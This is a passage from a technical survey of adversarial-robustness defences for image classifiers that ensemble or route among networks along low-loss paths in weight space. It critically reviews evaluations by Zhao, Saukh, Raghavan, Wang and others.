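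The first step needs the losses to be equal throughout a small neighbourhood of each image, so equal losses at the images themselves would not justify it. If the losses were equal throughout the neighbourhood, the Hessians would be equal too. λ_max would then be constant along the path, and so would the robustness loss under the second-order approximation. The barrier that Zhao and colleagues measured is therefore evidence against their assumption. This favours the defence, because if the assumption held, adversarial examples would transfer completely between networks on the path.

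A smaller problem is that the proof uses the best first-order step for an ℓ2 budget, while the experiments used an ℓ∞ budget, for which the best step follows the sign of each gradient entry. The measured correlation doesn't depend on the proof. The bounds of Yang and colleagues show that low curvature also helps defenders for reasons unrelated to the proposition, but the claim that curvature causes the barrier remains unproved.

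### Combining networks from the path

An appendix to the same paper contains the most direct test of a path ensemble. Zhao and colleagues joined two independently trained VGG networks with an ordinary curve, drew values of t at random and averaged the outputs of the networks at those points. The attacker made adversarial examples on one endpoint and knew nothing about the path or the other networks on it. The ensemble reduced attack success only from 85% to 79%, even though diversity should help most against this kind of attacker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because adversarial examples transfer easily between similar networks.

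The way the networks were sampled probably made the result worse. When t is uniform on a Bézier curve, the attacked endpoint makes up more than half of the mix in about 29% of draws, so part of the ensemble was probably closely related to the attacked network. A defender who suspects that one endpoint has leaked would do better to sample from the half of the curve nearer the other endpoint.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues don't define the success rate for this test. The 85% is presumably the rate on the endpoint itself. If it is the share of all test images whose classification the attack changed from right to wrong, it couldn't exceed 88%, and the attack was almost completely successful. If it counts only images that the endpoint had classified correctly, the attack failed on 15% of them despite having full access to the network, which would make it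 unusually weak. They also don't state how many networks they combined.

The most important missing baseline is an ensemble of independently trained networks, tested on the same adversarial examples. Without it, the 79% could mean that networks on a path are too alike, or only that adversarial examples transfer well between any two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The second explanation is plausible, because 79% is within the range of transfer rates found for independently trained networks, from about 69% (Hwang and colleagues) to about 90% (Zhang and colleagues). The architectures, datasets and budgets differ, so the comparison is rough.

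Testing the second endpoint alone would have given another useful baseline. If the attack also succeeded on 79% of images against that network, the networks in between added no protection. Success rates for single networks at each value of t would show where along the curve transfer begins to fall. Tests at smaller budgets would show whether the ensemble helps more when the attacker can change each image less.

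Zhao and colleagues measured the angle between input gradients only on paths whose endpoints contained backdoors or deliberately injected errors. On those paths, the gradients were consistently more similar to an endpoint's for clean images than for tampered ones. The same measurement on a path between ordinary networks would have given a first estimate of how much adversarial examples would transfer.

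### Egyptian Mirrors

Saukh (2024), in *Escaping Adversarial Attacks with Egyptian Mirrors*, reports a much larger gain from a defence that uses straight paths. The defence aligns several independently trained networks in pairs by reordering their neurons, so that the straight line between each pair has low loss. The idea builds on *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, in which Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, including Saukh, conjecture that two networks trained by stochastic gradient descent will usually have no loss barrier on the straight line between them once their neurons are in matching order.

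The defence keeps moving along these lines and often switches direction arbitrarily. Saukh calls it a weight-space ensemble. It averages the networks' weights instead of combining their outputs, so it is not strictly a path ensemble. Its protection depends on the attacker being unable to predict which average will classify the next image.

Egyptian Mirrors improved test accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks by up to 8% for a two-layer fully connected network on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and by up to 33% for a VGG11 on CIFAR-10. The abstract of this six-page workshop paper omits what the attacker knew, the perturbation budgets, the accuracy of the undefended networks, and whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements. If a network had 30% accuracy under attack, a relative improvement of 33% would be only about 10 points.

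A rough calculation shows how much the movement could protect against an attacker who has only one of the original networks, A. Suppose the outputs along each line mix in the same proportions as the weights, which is roughly what *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* found on ordinary images. Suppose also that the original networks have perpendicular gradients of equal length. A small step along A's gradient then has its full effect on A and half that effect on a network halfway between A and B. It has no effect on B or on networks along any line that doesn't start at A.

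With n original networks, a randomly chosen line includes A with probability 2/n, and a random position on that line gives A half of the mix on average. The average effect of the attack is therefore 1/n of its effect on A alone. An ensemble that averages the outputs of the n original networks reduces the effect by the same factor. To first order, sampling a network from these lines gives no more protection on average than combining the original networks' outputs, but it saves computation because only one network has to classify each image.

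If the attack in Saukh's test targeted the moving defence itself, accuracy could have risen because the attack missed perturbations that fool most of the networks. Each PGD step might follow the gradient of a different network, making such perturbations hard to find in a short attack. Randomness can make a defence look much more robust than it is in this way. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, reduced another randomised defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

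### A generator of weights

A defender can also train one network to produce the weights of others. Deutsch, Nijkamp and Yang (2019), in *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks*, trained a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a complete set of weights for a classifier. Its training minimises

λ · (average loss of the generated networks) − (entropy of their weights)

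Entropy measures how widely the generated weights spread, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and diversity. Before computing the entropy, Deutsch and colleagues rescale the weights to a standard form so that rescaled copies of one network do not increase it. They do not correct for networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

The generated networks form a low-loss surface with several dimensions, which extends the idea of a low-loss path. Gradually changing the generator's input from one random value to another produces a continuous curve of accurate networks. Accuracy dropped along the straight line between the same two sets of weights, so the generator was doing more than adding noise to one good network. With MNFG, an earlier generator used for comparison, accuracy held along the straight line.

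Deutsch and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits, using small convolutional networks with 20,018 weights. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random and altered the image with a single gradient step to push one generated network towards that label, using perturbations of up to 24% of the full pixel range. They then tested the altered images on an ensemble of 100 generated networks. The attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against the single network, both for their generator and for MNFG. They plot the success rates but don't state them in the text.

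This test is easy for the defence to pass because the attack uses only one step and aims for a particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve on an unfamiliar network than causing any mistake. The test also includes no comparison with independently trained networks. MNFG's ensemble reduced attack success too, although its networks are connected by straight lines along which accuracy stays high, so passing this test doesn't require networks spread over a curved surface.

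The generator was less successful with larger networks, even on clean images. On CIFAR-10, ten ordinarily trained ResNet-32 networks had an average accuracy of 91.0%, and their majority vote reached 95.0%. Ten generated networks averaged 83.6% and reached 90.4% by voting. Without the entropy term, generated networks averaged 88.2%, but voting added less than 0.1 percentage points, so they were nearly copies of one another. The entropy term therefore made the networks more diverse but considerably less accurate.

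High entropy can also be misleading. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that a generator can vary some filters greatly while giving them very small weights in the next layer, so the variation barely affects the output.

### Random noise around one network

RPENN (randomly perturbed ensemble neural networks) needs no extra training. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) copy a trained network m times and replace each weight w in each copy with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean w and standard deviation λ|w|, so large and small weights change by similar proportions. The copies then vote on each image.

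Potdevin and colleagues applied RPENN to VGG19 on ImageNet, using 35,104 validation images that the original network classified correctly. With λ = 0.05 and seven copies, the ensemble still got more than 99% of these images right. When λ was above 0.5, it got fewer than half right.

In Potdevin and colleagues' test, the attacker could read the original network's weights but didn't know the random numbers that the defence would use. They made adversarial examples on the unprotected network with six standard attacks at their default settings, then gave the images to the defence. They call this attacker white-box, but the attacks never used the gradients of the randomised copies, so the test in effect measured transfer from the original network to noisy versions of itself.

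They compared RPENN with simpler methods, including adding random noise to the image without changing the network. To their surprise, adding noise to the image worked best overall. A large RPENN ensemble was similarly accurate on clean and adversarial images, but it was slower, and individual adversarial examples fooled a larger share of its random versions.

If noise on the image works at least as well as changing the network, RPENN's success in these tests is poor evidence that its copies compute their answers differently. Fort and colleagues also found that small random changes to a network's weights produce very little diversity. RPENN more likely succeeded because the adversarial examples were fragile. Some of the attacks, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any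 disturbance can push it back. An attacker could prevent this by moving the image slightly further across.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. The L-BFGS attack also looks for small perturbations, and all the defences did worse against it than against the other five attacks.

### Why one test gained 6 points and another 33

The size of the perturbation could explain the whole difference between the results of Zhao and colleagues and those of Saukh. Suppose the step needed to fool a network along its own gradient is spread evenly across images between zero and some maximum R, and that a step made against network A is 40% as effective against the defended system as against A. The same defence then gives very different gains at different perturbation sizes.

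| Budget | Success on A | Success on the defence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1R | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 0.55R | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| R | 100% | 40% | 60 |
| 2.35R | 100% | 94% | 6 |

The gain from the defence is greatest at an intermediate budget, where the attack is just strong enough to fool A on every image. When the budget is very small, the attack rarely works, so the defence has little to prevent, and when it is very large, even a weakened attack succeeds.

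The same effect occurs in real ensembles. Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty lost most of its benefit when the perturbation budget tripled. Zhao and colleagues probably used the same budget of 8/255 for their ensemble as for their other attacks, which is large for ordinarily trained networks. If Saukh used a smaller budget, a gain of 33 points wouldn't require more diverse networks.

The kind of attack matters too, since FGSM often leaves an ordinary network with some accuracy, while PGD usually leaves almost none. Saukh used both, and "up to 33%" is the best result among those tested. The gain for the traffic-sign network was at most 8%, so the result depends heavily on the network and dataset even within one study. That smaller gain is close to the 6 points of Zhao and colleagues.

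Some of the difference could still be real. The attacked endpoint contributes substantially to the weights of most networks on a Bézier curve, whereas Egyptian Mirrors can switch to a line between two other networks that share no weights with the attacked one. This advantage would come from using several independently trained networks, so an ordinary ensemble of the same networks should have it too. To find out whether the paths themselves help, a defender would have to test Egyptian Mirrors and the ordinary ensemble on the same adversarial examples at several budgets.

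## Functionally invariant paths and the ensembles built from them

A functionally invariant path is a series of small changes to a trained network's weights, each chosen so that the network's outputs barely change. In *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, Raghavan, Tharwat and colleagues (2022) combined ten networks from such a path and reported a much larger gain against adversarial examples than the 6 points that Zhao and colleagues got from a Bézier curve.

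The method grew out of earlier work on the geometry of weight space. *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (2020) used a similar measure of functional change to study damaged networks, and *Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics* (2020) looked for paths from a dense network to one with fewer non-zero weights. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the full method in October 2024, according to Caltech's *New algorithm enables neural networks to learn continuously*. Two of the method's inventors, Guruprasad Raghavan and Matt Thomson, had already started a company to develop it.

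### Measuring a change in function

Let f(x, w) be the outputs of a network with weights w on an image x. The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. For a small step d in weight space,

f(x, w + d) ≈ f(x, w) + J · d

so the squared size of the change in the outputs is

‖J · d‖² = dᵀ · g · d, where g = Jᵀ · J

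The matrix g, called the metric tensor, measures the distance between two nearby networks by how much their outputs differ rather than their weights. For a set of images, Raghavan and colleagues average the matrices for the individual images. A direction d is flat if dᵀgd is zero or close to it.

Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive output means "cat". On the image (1, 1), its Jacobian with respect to the weights is (1, 1). Adding (0.1, 0.1) to the weights raises the output by 0.2, but adding (−0.1, 0.1) leaves it unchanged. A defender can follow this flat direction from the weights (2, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2), and the output on the image stays at 2.

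An attacker who has only the starting network will follow its input gradient and lower x₁. A step of length 1 changes the image to (0, 1).

| Weights | Output on the original image | Output on the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The attack brings the first network to the point of making a mistake, has half as much effect on the second, and has no effect on the third. The three networks agree on the original image but respond differently to the perturbation, as a path ensemble requires. If the defender had also held the output constant on the perturbed image, no flat direction would have remained, because the perturbed image fixes w₂ and the original image then fixes w₁.

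In this example the flat direction is the same everywhere, but in real networks it changes along the path. A network that computes w₁w₂x has the Jacobian (w₂, w₁) at x = 1. At the weights (1, 1), the flat direction is (1, −1), but following it to (2, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0. Recomputing the Jacobian after each short step keeps the network close to the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Raghavan and colleagues criticise orthogonal gradient descent for the same reason. That earlier method keeps avoiding directions computed for previous tasks, but those directions become invalid as the network moves away from where it was trained.

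### Choosing each step

A path can also pursue a second goal, such as learning a new task or setting weights to zero. If L is a loss for that goal, each step solves

minimise over d: dᵀ · g · d + β · (∇L · d), with the length of d fixed at r

and the new weights are w + d. Here ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the weights. The first term keeps the outputs stable, the second lowers L, and β sets the balance.

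Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier μ for the fixed length, gives the step explicitly:

d = −(β/2) · (g + μI)⁻¹ · ∇L

where I is the identity matrix. Without g, this would be ordinary gradient descent on L. With it, the step shrinks the gradient in directions that change the outputs a lot and leaves it large in flat ones.

In the two-weight network, suppose the second goal is to reduce w₁. When w₁ falls by 0.1, w₂ rises by 0.091 and the output falls by 0.009 if μ = 0.1, whereas the same reduction in w₁ raises w₂ by 0.009 and lowers the output by 0.091 if μ = 10. A shorter step makes μ larger unless β shrinks in proportion, because the output term depends on the square of the step length while the second goal depends on the length itself. With a fixed β, a very short step would leave the outputs almost unconstrained.

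For a large network, g is too big to compute directly. The VGG16 in the adversarial experiment has 130 million weights, so g would have about 17 quadrillion entries. Raghavan and colleagues instead sample points in a small ball around the current weights and use gradient descent to find a good step. This is feasible because they can estimate the change in the outputs by running the old and new networks on the same images.

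Each step only approximately preserves the network's outputs, and small errors can add up. If each of 100 steps changes an output by 0.01 in the same direction, the total change is 1. Each network along the path therefore still needs an accuracy check.

### Directions that are flat only on the sampled images

For their ensemble, Raghavan and colleagues set L to zero, so the only requirement was to move through weight space while keeping the outputs on CIFAR-10 images stable. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the network has ten outputs for each, so keeping them all fixed imposes at most 500,000 constraints on a small step. A network with 130 million weights therefore has at least 129.5 million independent directions that leave every output on every training image unchanged, to first order. If the defender estimates g from a batch of 512 images, there are at most 5,120 constraints.

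Some of these directions are useless for defence because they don't change the function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how symmetries divide weight space into classes of networks that compute the same function. For example, every network on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 gives the same output for any given x. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

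However, these rescalings account for only about 12,000 of the 129.5 million flat directions, one for each hidden channel or unit in a standard VGG16. A randomly chosen flat direction would therefore almost always change the function somewhere away from the training images. But it may not change the function near those images, where adversarial examples lie, and without such changes the path would give no protection.

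### How the method differs from curve finding

Curve finding searches for a route between two trained networks. A functionally invariant path starts from only one and has no set destination, so a defender can apply it to an existing classifier without training another from scratch. It requires more storage, however, because the path has no formula. An ensemble of ten members requires storing ten full copies of the network, whereas three sets of weights define a whole Bézier curve.

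Curve finding keeps only the average loss low, so individual predictions can change, as they did along Fort and colleagues' path. Raghavan and colleagues' method keeps the outputs close to constant, which limits functional diversity on the images it samples but gives the defender more control over clean accuracy.

The method's other uses suggest that such a path can go far from its start. Raghavan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, to predict ratings in Yelp reviews, and then taught it to classify film reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 92% on the film reviews but reduced accuracy on Yelp from 69.9% to 17% within 30 training steps. The invariant path also reached 92% but kept Yelp accuracy at about 70%, and it was much longer than the path fine-tuning took through weight space.

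Vision transformers gave a similar result. After learning five ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100 one after another, ViT-B averaged 91.2% accuracy, compared with 94.5% when it learned all 50 classes at once. Each task took about 3.5 hours with the invariant path and 2.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. These experiments are good evidence that a network can move far in weight space and keep what it has learned. But in each of them a second task pushed the network away from its starting point, and the adversarial ensemble was built without a second task.

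### The adversarial experiment

Raghavan and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 92% test accuracy and made adversarial versions of the test images with PGD. They then sampled ten networks along an invariant path, converted each network's scores to probabilities with softmax, and added the probabilities to get the ensemble's answer.

They compared the result with ten independently trained networks and with two methods from earlier sections, fast geometric ensembling and the diversity training method ADP. The ensemble figures are averages over three trials with 10,000 adversarial images.

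| System | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|
| One VGG16 | 37% |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 41.7% ± 0.34 |
| ADP | 43.84% ± 7.8 |
| Functionally invariant path | 55.61% ± 1.1 |

The path ensemble recovered about a third of the 55 points that the single network lost to the attack. Its lead over fast geometric ensembling is much larger than the variation between trials. Its lead over ADP is less certain because ADP's accuracy varied widely.

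Raghavan and colleagues used a transfer attack, generating the adversarial images on a single surrogate network without computing gradients through the ensemble. The experiment therefore measures protection against an attacker who has one network and doesn't adapt to the defence. Beating ADP in this test is no evidence of resistance to a direct attack, since AutoAttack reduced an ADP ensemble's accuracy to zero in experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

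The main text doesn't specify the perturbation budget, the number of PGD steps or the surrogate. If the surrogate was the same VGG16 that kept 37% accuracy, the attack was weak, because PGD with a network's own gradients reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero at the usual budgets. If the surrogate was a separate network, the attack transferred to the VGG16 on roughly 60% of the images the VGG16 normally classifies correctly, a little below the 69% that Hwang and colleagues found between copies of ResNet-50. In either case, the perturbations were weak enough for a defence to help. The gain might be much smaller against an attacker with a larger budget or a method designed for transfer.

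### Why the path might beat independent networks

Raghavan and colleagues report that the path ensemble beat an ensemble of independently trained networks by 20.62%. This is the most surprising part of the result, because independently trained networks differ more from one another than networks from a single run in almost every other test. If the 20.62% means percentage points, the independent ensemble had 35.0% accuracy, slightly less than the single VGG16. If it is a relative improvement, the independent ensemble had 46.1% accuracy.

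The lower figure is possible because combining networks reduces accuracy on images where most members make the same mistake, even if a few get the answer right. But the lower figure would mean that ten independent networks did worse than a fast geometric ensemble, whose members are usually less diverse. With the higher figure, the ensembles would rank in a more familiar order, except for the one built from the invariant path.

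Raghavan and colleagues attribute the path's success to two properties:

- **Representation diversity:** the members' internal activations differed more than those of the independent networks in layers 1 to 6, measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.
- **Low coherence with the surrogate:** the path's members were less aligned with the network used to make the adversarial images.

They argue that different early layers extract different local features, so the members don't all rely on the same misleading patterns. This is plausible, but the activation scores only weakly support it. A method that holds the outputs constant while changing the weights will naturally produce early layers that differ and later layers that compensate, as in the rejoined ResNet of Csiszárik and colleagues.

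Coherence is more directly related to transfer, because in work on ensemble defences it usually means the cosine between input gradients. But an ensemble can have a low cosine with the surrogate even if its members are identical. In the two-weight example, ten copies of the network (0, 2) would completely resist the attack made on (2, 0), but an attacker who obtained one of the copies could fool all ten.

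The individual networks might also have become harder to fool as they moved along the path, perhaps because their input gradients became shorter. In the two-weight network, for example, the input gradient at (2, 0) has length 2, and a perturbation of length 1 can bring the output from 2 to zero. At (1, 1) the gradient has length 1.41, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1.41. If so, a defender could use one of these harder-to-fool networks alone instead of running the whole ensemble.

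The accuracy of the individual members on the adversarial images would help separate these explanations. If each member alone had about 37% accuracy, the ensemble's 55.61% came from combining networks that fail on different images. If each member already had about 55%, combining them added little. Raghavan and colleagues plot the members' accuracy beside the ensemble's but discuss only the ensemble's in the text.

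Another useful control would be an ensemble of noisy copies, made by moving the weights randomly by the same amount without trying to keep the outputs constant. Potdevin and colleagues found that random noise can undo many weak adversarial examples, so the invariant-path ensemble would need to be more robust than these copies at the same clean accuracy before a defender could attribute the gain to the path's geometry.

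### Selecting members for diversity

An invariant path can supply many more networks than an ensemble needs, so the defender has to choose among them. Raghavan and colleagues sampled ten networks along the path, but their main text gives no rule for selecting the most diverse ones and no comparison with a different ten from the same path. The experiment supports using networks from the path, but it doesn't show how much accuracy careful selection would add.

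Selection rules have to approximate diversity for networks of realistic size. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* that computing the diversity of just two networks exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

Measured transfer is a better guide for choosing ensemble members than weight distance or activation similarity. A defender could save 50 networks along the path, discard any with poor clean accuracy, attack each of the rest with PGD, and test the resulting images on all the others. This gives 2,450 transfer rates if none are discarded. The defender would then start with the most accurate network and repeatedly add the one whose highest transfer rate, to or from any network already chosen, is lowest.

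Using the highest rate matters because an average can hide a pair of nearly identical networks. Networks early in the path are likely to be similar to the starting network, so this rule would probably favour well-separated points. The selected networks may look diverse partly because they happened to do well on the images used to choose them, so the defender should test the final ensemble on new images with a different attack.

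The second goal, L, could make the members diverse more directly. Raghavan and colleagues set L to zero when they built their ensemble, so any diversity was a by-product of moving through flat directions. A defender could instead set L to the average cosine between the new network's input gradients and those of the networks already saved. Each step would then keep the outputs on clean images stable while turning the gradients away from directions that earlier members share. L should also include the length of the gradients near each image, because the ensembles that Yang and colleagues trained with a cosine penalty alone had no accuracy under a direct PGD attack.

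## Paths between adversarially trained networks

For most images, a direct attack fools nearly every network on a path between two ordinarily trained ones. If a defender trains both endpoints adversarially, the networks on the path resist some attacks on their own. The path is then useful only if choosing among these networks or combining them adds to that resistance.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the norm used in training, which leaves a gap for a path to fill. Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓp Attacks*, tested a 110-layer ResNet trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 49.0% under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, but only 29.7% under ℓ2 PGD with ε = 1 and 16.6% under ℓ1 PGD with ε = 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker move 12 of an image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other. Training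 included no such concentrated changes, because no value could move by more than about 0.03.

### A curve trained against several norms

Robust mode connectivity, the method of Wang, Li and Liu, joins two networks trained against different norms, such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It works like ordinary curve finding, except that the bend of the Bézier curve trains on adversarial examples:

minimise over θ the average over t of [ maximise over δ: L(φ(t), x + δ, y) ]

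where δ may lie within either norm's budget. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw t at random and build the network at that point on the curve.
2. From the current version of each image, take one attack step suited to ℓ∞ and another suited to ℓ2, and pull each result back within its own budget.
3. Keep whichever result has the higher loss, and repeat from step 2.
4. After the last attack step, update the bend on the images that remain.

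Steps 2 and 3 together form an attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). An earlier defence of the same name trains a single network with this attack, so it is the natural baseline. Both candidate steps start from the same image and can share one gradient, so an epoch takes about as long as in ordinary adversarial training.

### Choosing one network

Wang, Li and Liu trained each endpoint for 150 epochs and the curve for another 50, then picked the network on the curve with the highest worst-case accuracy over the two norms. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD, with ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 1 for ℓ2.

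| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 29.66% |
| MSD | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 45.92% |
| Best network on the curve | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 48.19% |

The gain of 2.27 points over MSD comes entirely from choosing one well-balanced network. The defender deploys that network alone, so the result is no evidence that combining networks from the curve adds robustness. The chosen network is slightly worse than the MSD network under ℓ∞ attack and better only under ℓ2 attack. Producing it took 350 epochs of training in total, compared with 200 for MSD, although the two endpoints can train in parallel.

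A second stage repeats the search on a new curve, whose endpoints are good networks from the first curve trained further against single norms. This raised the lowest accuracy from 48.19% to 48.8% when both endpoints came from the same network and to 48.89% when they came from different ones. Wang, Li and Liu take the second figure as a sign that a more diverse population helps, but the difference is about nine test images in 10,000.

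The second stage had a clearer advantage when ℓ1 attacks were added. Its best network kept at least 46.21% accuracy under each of the three PGD attacks, while the MSD network fell to 40.14% under the worst of them.

### Averaging several networks

Wang, Li and Hero developed a faster version, efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC), and added an ensemble that averages the outputs of several networks on the curve. The 2025 revision of Wang, Li and Liu's paper includes both. ERMC trains one endpoint against ℓ∞ attacks, then retrains a copy of it against ℓ1 attacks for ten epochs to produce the second. This takes about 36% less computing time than training the two endpoints separately.

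The choice of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ follows a theorem by Croce and Hein. If a classifier is linear around an image, every point between two correctly classified points is also correctly classified. Robustness to both norms therefore extends to all the points between the two sets of permitted perturbations, which guarantees an ℓ2 radius of

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − β + β²)

where β is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and the guaranteed radius is 0.61. Without the points in between, it would be only about 0.22. The ℓ2 attacks in the tests had a budget of 1, well beyond the guarantee, and real networks are not linear over such distances. The theorem is a reason to try these two norms, but it doesn't certify the result.

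Wang and colleagues choose evenly spaced ensemble members from the stretch of the curve where every network keeps at least 37% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and at least 43% under ℓ1 attack. The last four columns of the table give accuracy under AutoAttack in each norm and the share of images classified correctly under all three PGD attacks.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ∞ Auto | ℓ2 Auto | ℓ1 Auto | All three PGD |
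|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 81.35% | 40.14% | 37.87% | 45.90% | 45.27% | 38.35% |
| ERMC, one network | 82.66% | 46.54% | 44.88% | 45.88% | 43.97% | 41.94% |
| ERMC, three networks | 79.61% | 49.29% | 42.88% | 44.57% | 47.37% | 45.27% |
| ERMC, five networks | 79.41% | 55.46% | 49.33% | 50.55% | 52.41% | 51.41% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more networks. This holds under PGD but not under AutoAttack, where the ensemble of three is worse than the single network in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack results in ℓ∞ also widens, from 1.7 points for one network to more than 6 for either ensemble. Averaging seems to make PGD less effective without making the system correspondingly harder to fool, so the AutoAttack figures are more reliable. Under AutoAttack, five networks gain 4.5 points over one in ℓ∞, about half the gain under PGD.

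The 6.5-point rise in ℓ∞ accuracy from three networks to five is odd. If the qualifying stretch is unbroken, the ensemble of five contains the same three networks plus two that lie between them, and in-between networks added very little on ordinary paths. Perhaps the outer networks, which only just meet the thresholds, lower an average of three more than an average of five. But this can't be the whole explanation, because five networks also beat the best single one. Repeated training runs would show whether the dip at three is real.

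Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, but they don't specify whether the attacks followed the gradient of the ensemble's averaged output. If the attacks followed the gradient of a single member, the ensemble figures would measure how well attacks on that member transfer to the ensemble. At least one entry elsewhere in their results must be wrong, because the ℓ∞-trained baseline has 21.85% accuracy under all three PGD attacks together but only 16.61% under the ℓ1 attack alone.

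The gain may not come from the curve, so the most informative comparison would be with an ensemble of five separately trained robust networks. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove that combining adversarially trained classifiers can reduce error, and such an argument doesn't require the classifiers to share a path. Getting five robust networks from a curve would still take less compute, because each separately trained network needs its own adversarial training run.

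### Aligning neurons to lower the barrier

All of these curves have a bend trained on adversarial examples. When Zhao and colleagues trained the bend on clean images instead, they found a robustness barrier between adversarially trained endpoints. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, greatly reduced this barrier by reordering the neurons of one endpoint before finding the curve.

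Activation matching pairs the neurons of the two networks. In each layer, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation between activations. This takes little computation. On CIFAR-100, 2,500 images gave the same matching as 10,000.

Renumbering an endpoint's neurons can't change how robust it is. If renumbering lowers the barrier, then at least part of the barrier came from blending neurons with different functions, and that part is avoidable when moving between two robust solutions. Tatro and colleagues found more accurate robust networks on the aligned curves, which gives a defender better candidates to choose from.

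Their theorem offers weaker support. Alignment brings the preactivations (the inputs to a layer's neurons) of a network partway along a straight line closer to those of an endpoint. Following this through the layers lowers the upper bound on the loss along the line, and hence along the best curve, but doesn't guarantee that the loss itself is lower. In addition, the theorem covers alignment by distance between preactivations, whereas the experiments mostly match neurons by the correlation of their outputs, which worked better.

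Alignment could have a drawback for an ensemble. Tatro and colleagues found that it makes the middle network's activations more similar to those of the endpoints, neuron by neuron. Some of this similarity must come from putting the neurons in the same order. If the rest reflects shared features, the middle network would be more robust by itself but add less to an ensemble with the endpoints. Measuring how well adversarial examples transfer between networks along aligned and unaligned curves would show whether this happens.

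### Routing instead of averaging

Zhang and Wang argue in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) that averaging wastes the differences between networks on a robust curve. On CIFAR-100, they connected a WideResNet trained against ℓ1 attacks to one trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and used AutoAttack to measure accuracy along the curve. Accuracy under ℓ1 attack was generally higher near the ℓ1-trained network and accuracy under ℓ∞ attack near the ℓ∞-trained one, while accuracy under ℓ2 attack peaked at two points between them. These differences are better evidence of useful diversity than differences in activations or clean predictions, because they were measured under attack.

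Suppose an ℓ1 attack leaves the ℓ1-robust network with a margin of +1 (the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score) and two other networks with margins of −1 for the same wrong class. The three margins average −0.33, so the ensemble misclassifies the image. A system that sent the image only to the first network would classify it correctly.

Zhang and Wang build such a system as a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts. A small router scores the experts from the activations entering the layer, and only the expert with the top score runs. They construct it in five steps:

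1. Train the two endpoints, then train the curve between them against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, using MSD.
2. Test evenly spaced networks on the curve. Keep those whose lowest accuracy over the three norms is within two percentage points of the best on the curve.
3. From these candidates, choose the most accurate network on clean images and the most accurate under each of the three attacks.
4. Find the three layers whose weights have the largest gradients under attack, and give each layer four experts copied from the four chosen networks. Take all the other layers from the candidate closest to those four in weight space.
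5. Freeze the shared layers and train the experts and routers together, with a weight of 0.6 on the adversarial loss and 0.4 on the clean loss.

Each of the three layers has its own router, so there are 4³ = 64 possible routes through the network. Most routes mix experts from different points on the curve and so match no network on it, which is why the last step is necessary. The result isn't strictly a path ensemble, because it never combines the outputs of complete networks.

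Zhang and Wang trained only the 30% of the bend's weights with the largest initial gradients. This cut curve-training time by 36% and barely changed accuracy, which was 16.4% under ℓ∞ attack compared with 16.8% for full training. Training a random 30% of the weights instead reduced accuracy under the same attack to 12.4%.

They tested the system on CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a small vision transformer. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last column gives the share of images still classified correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

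| Dataset | Defence | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| | ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
| | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
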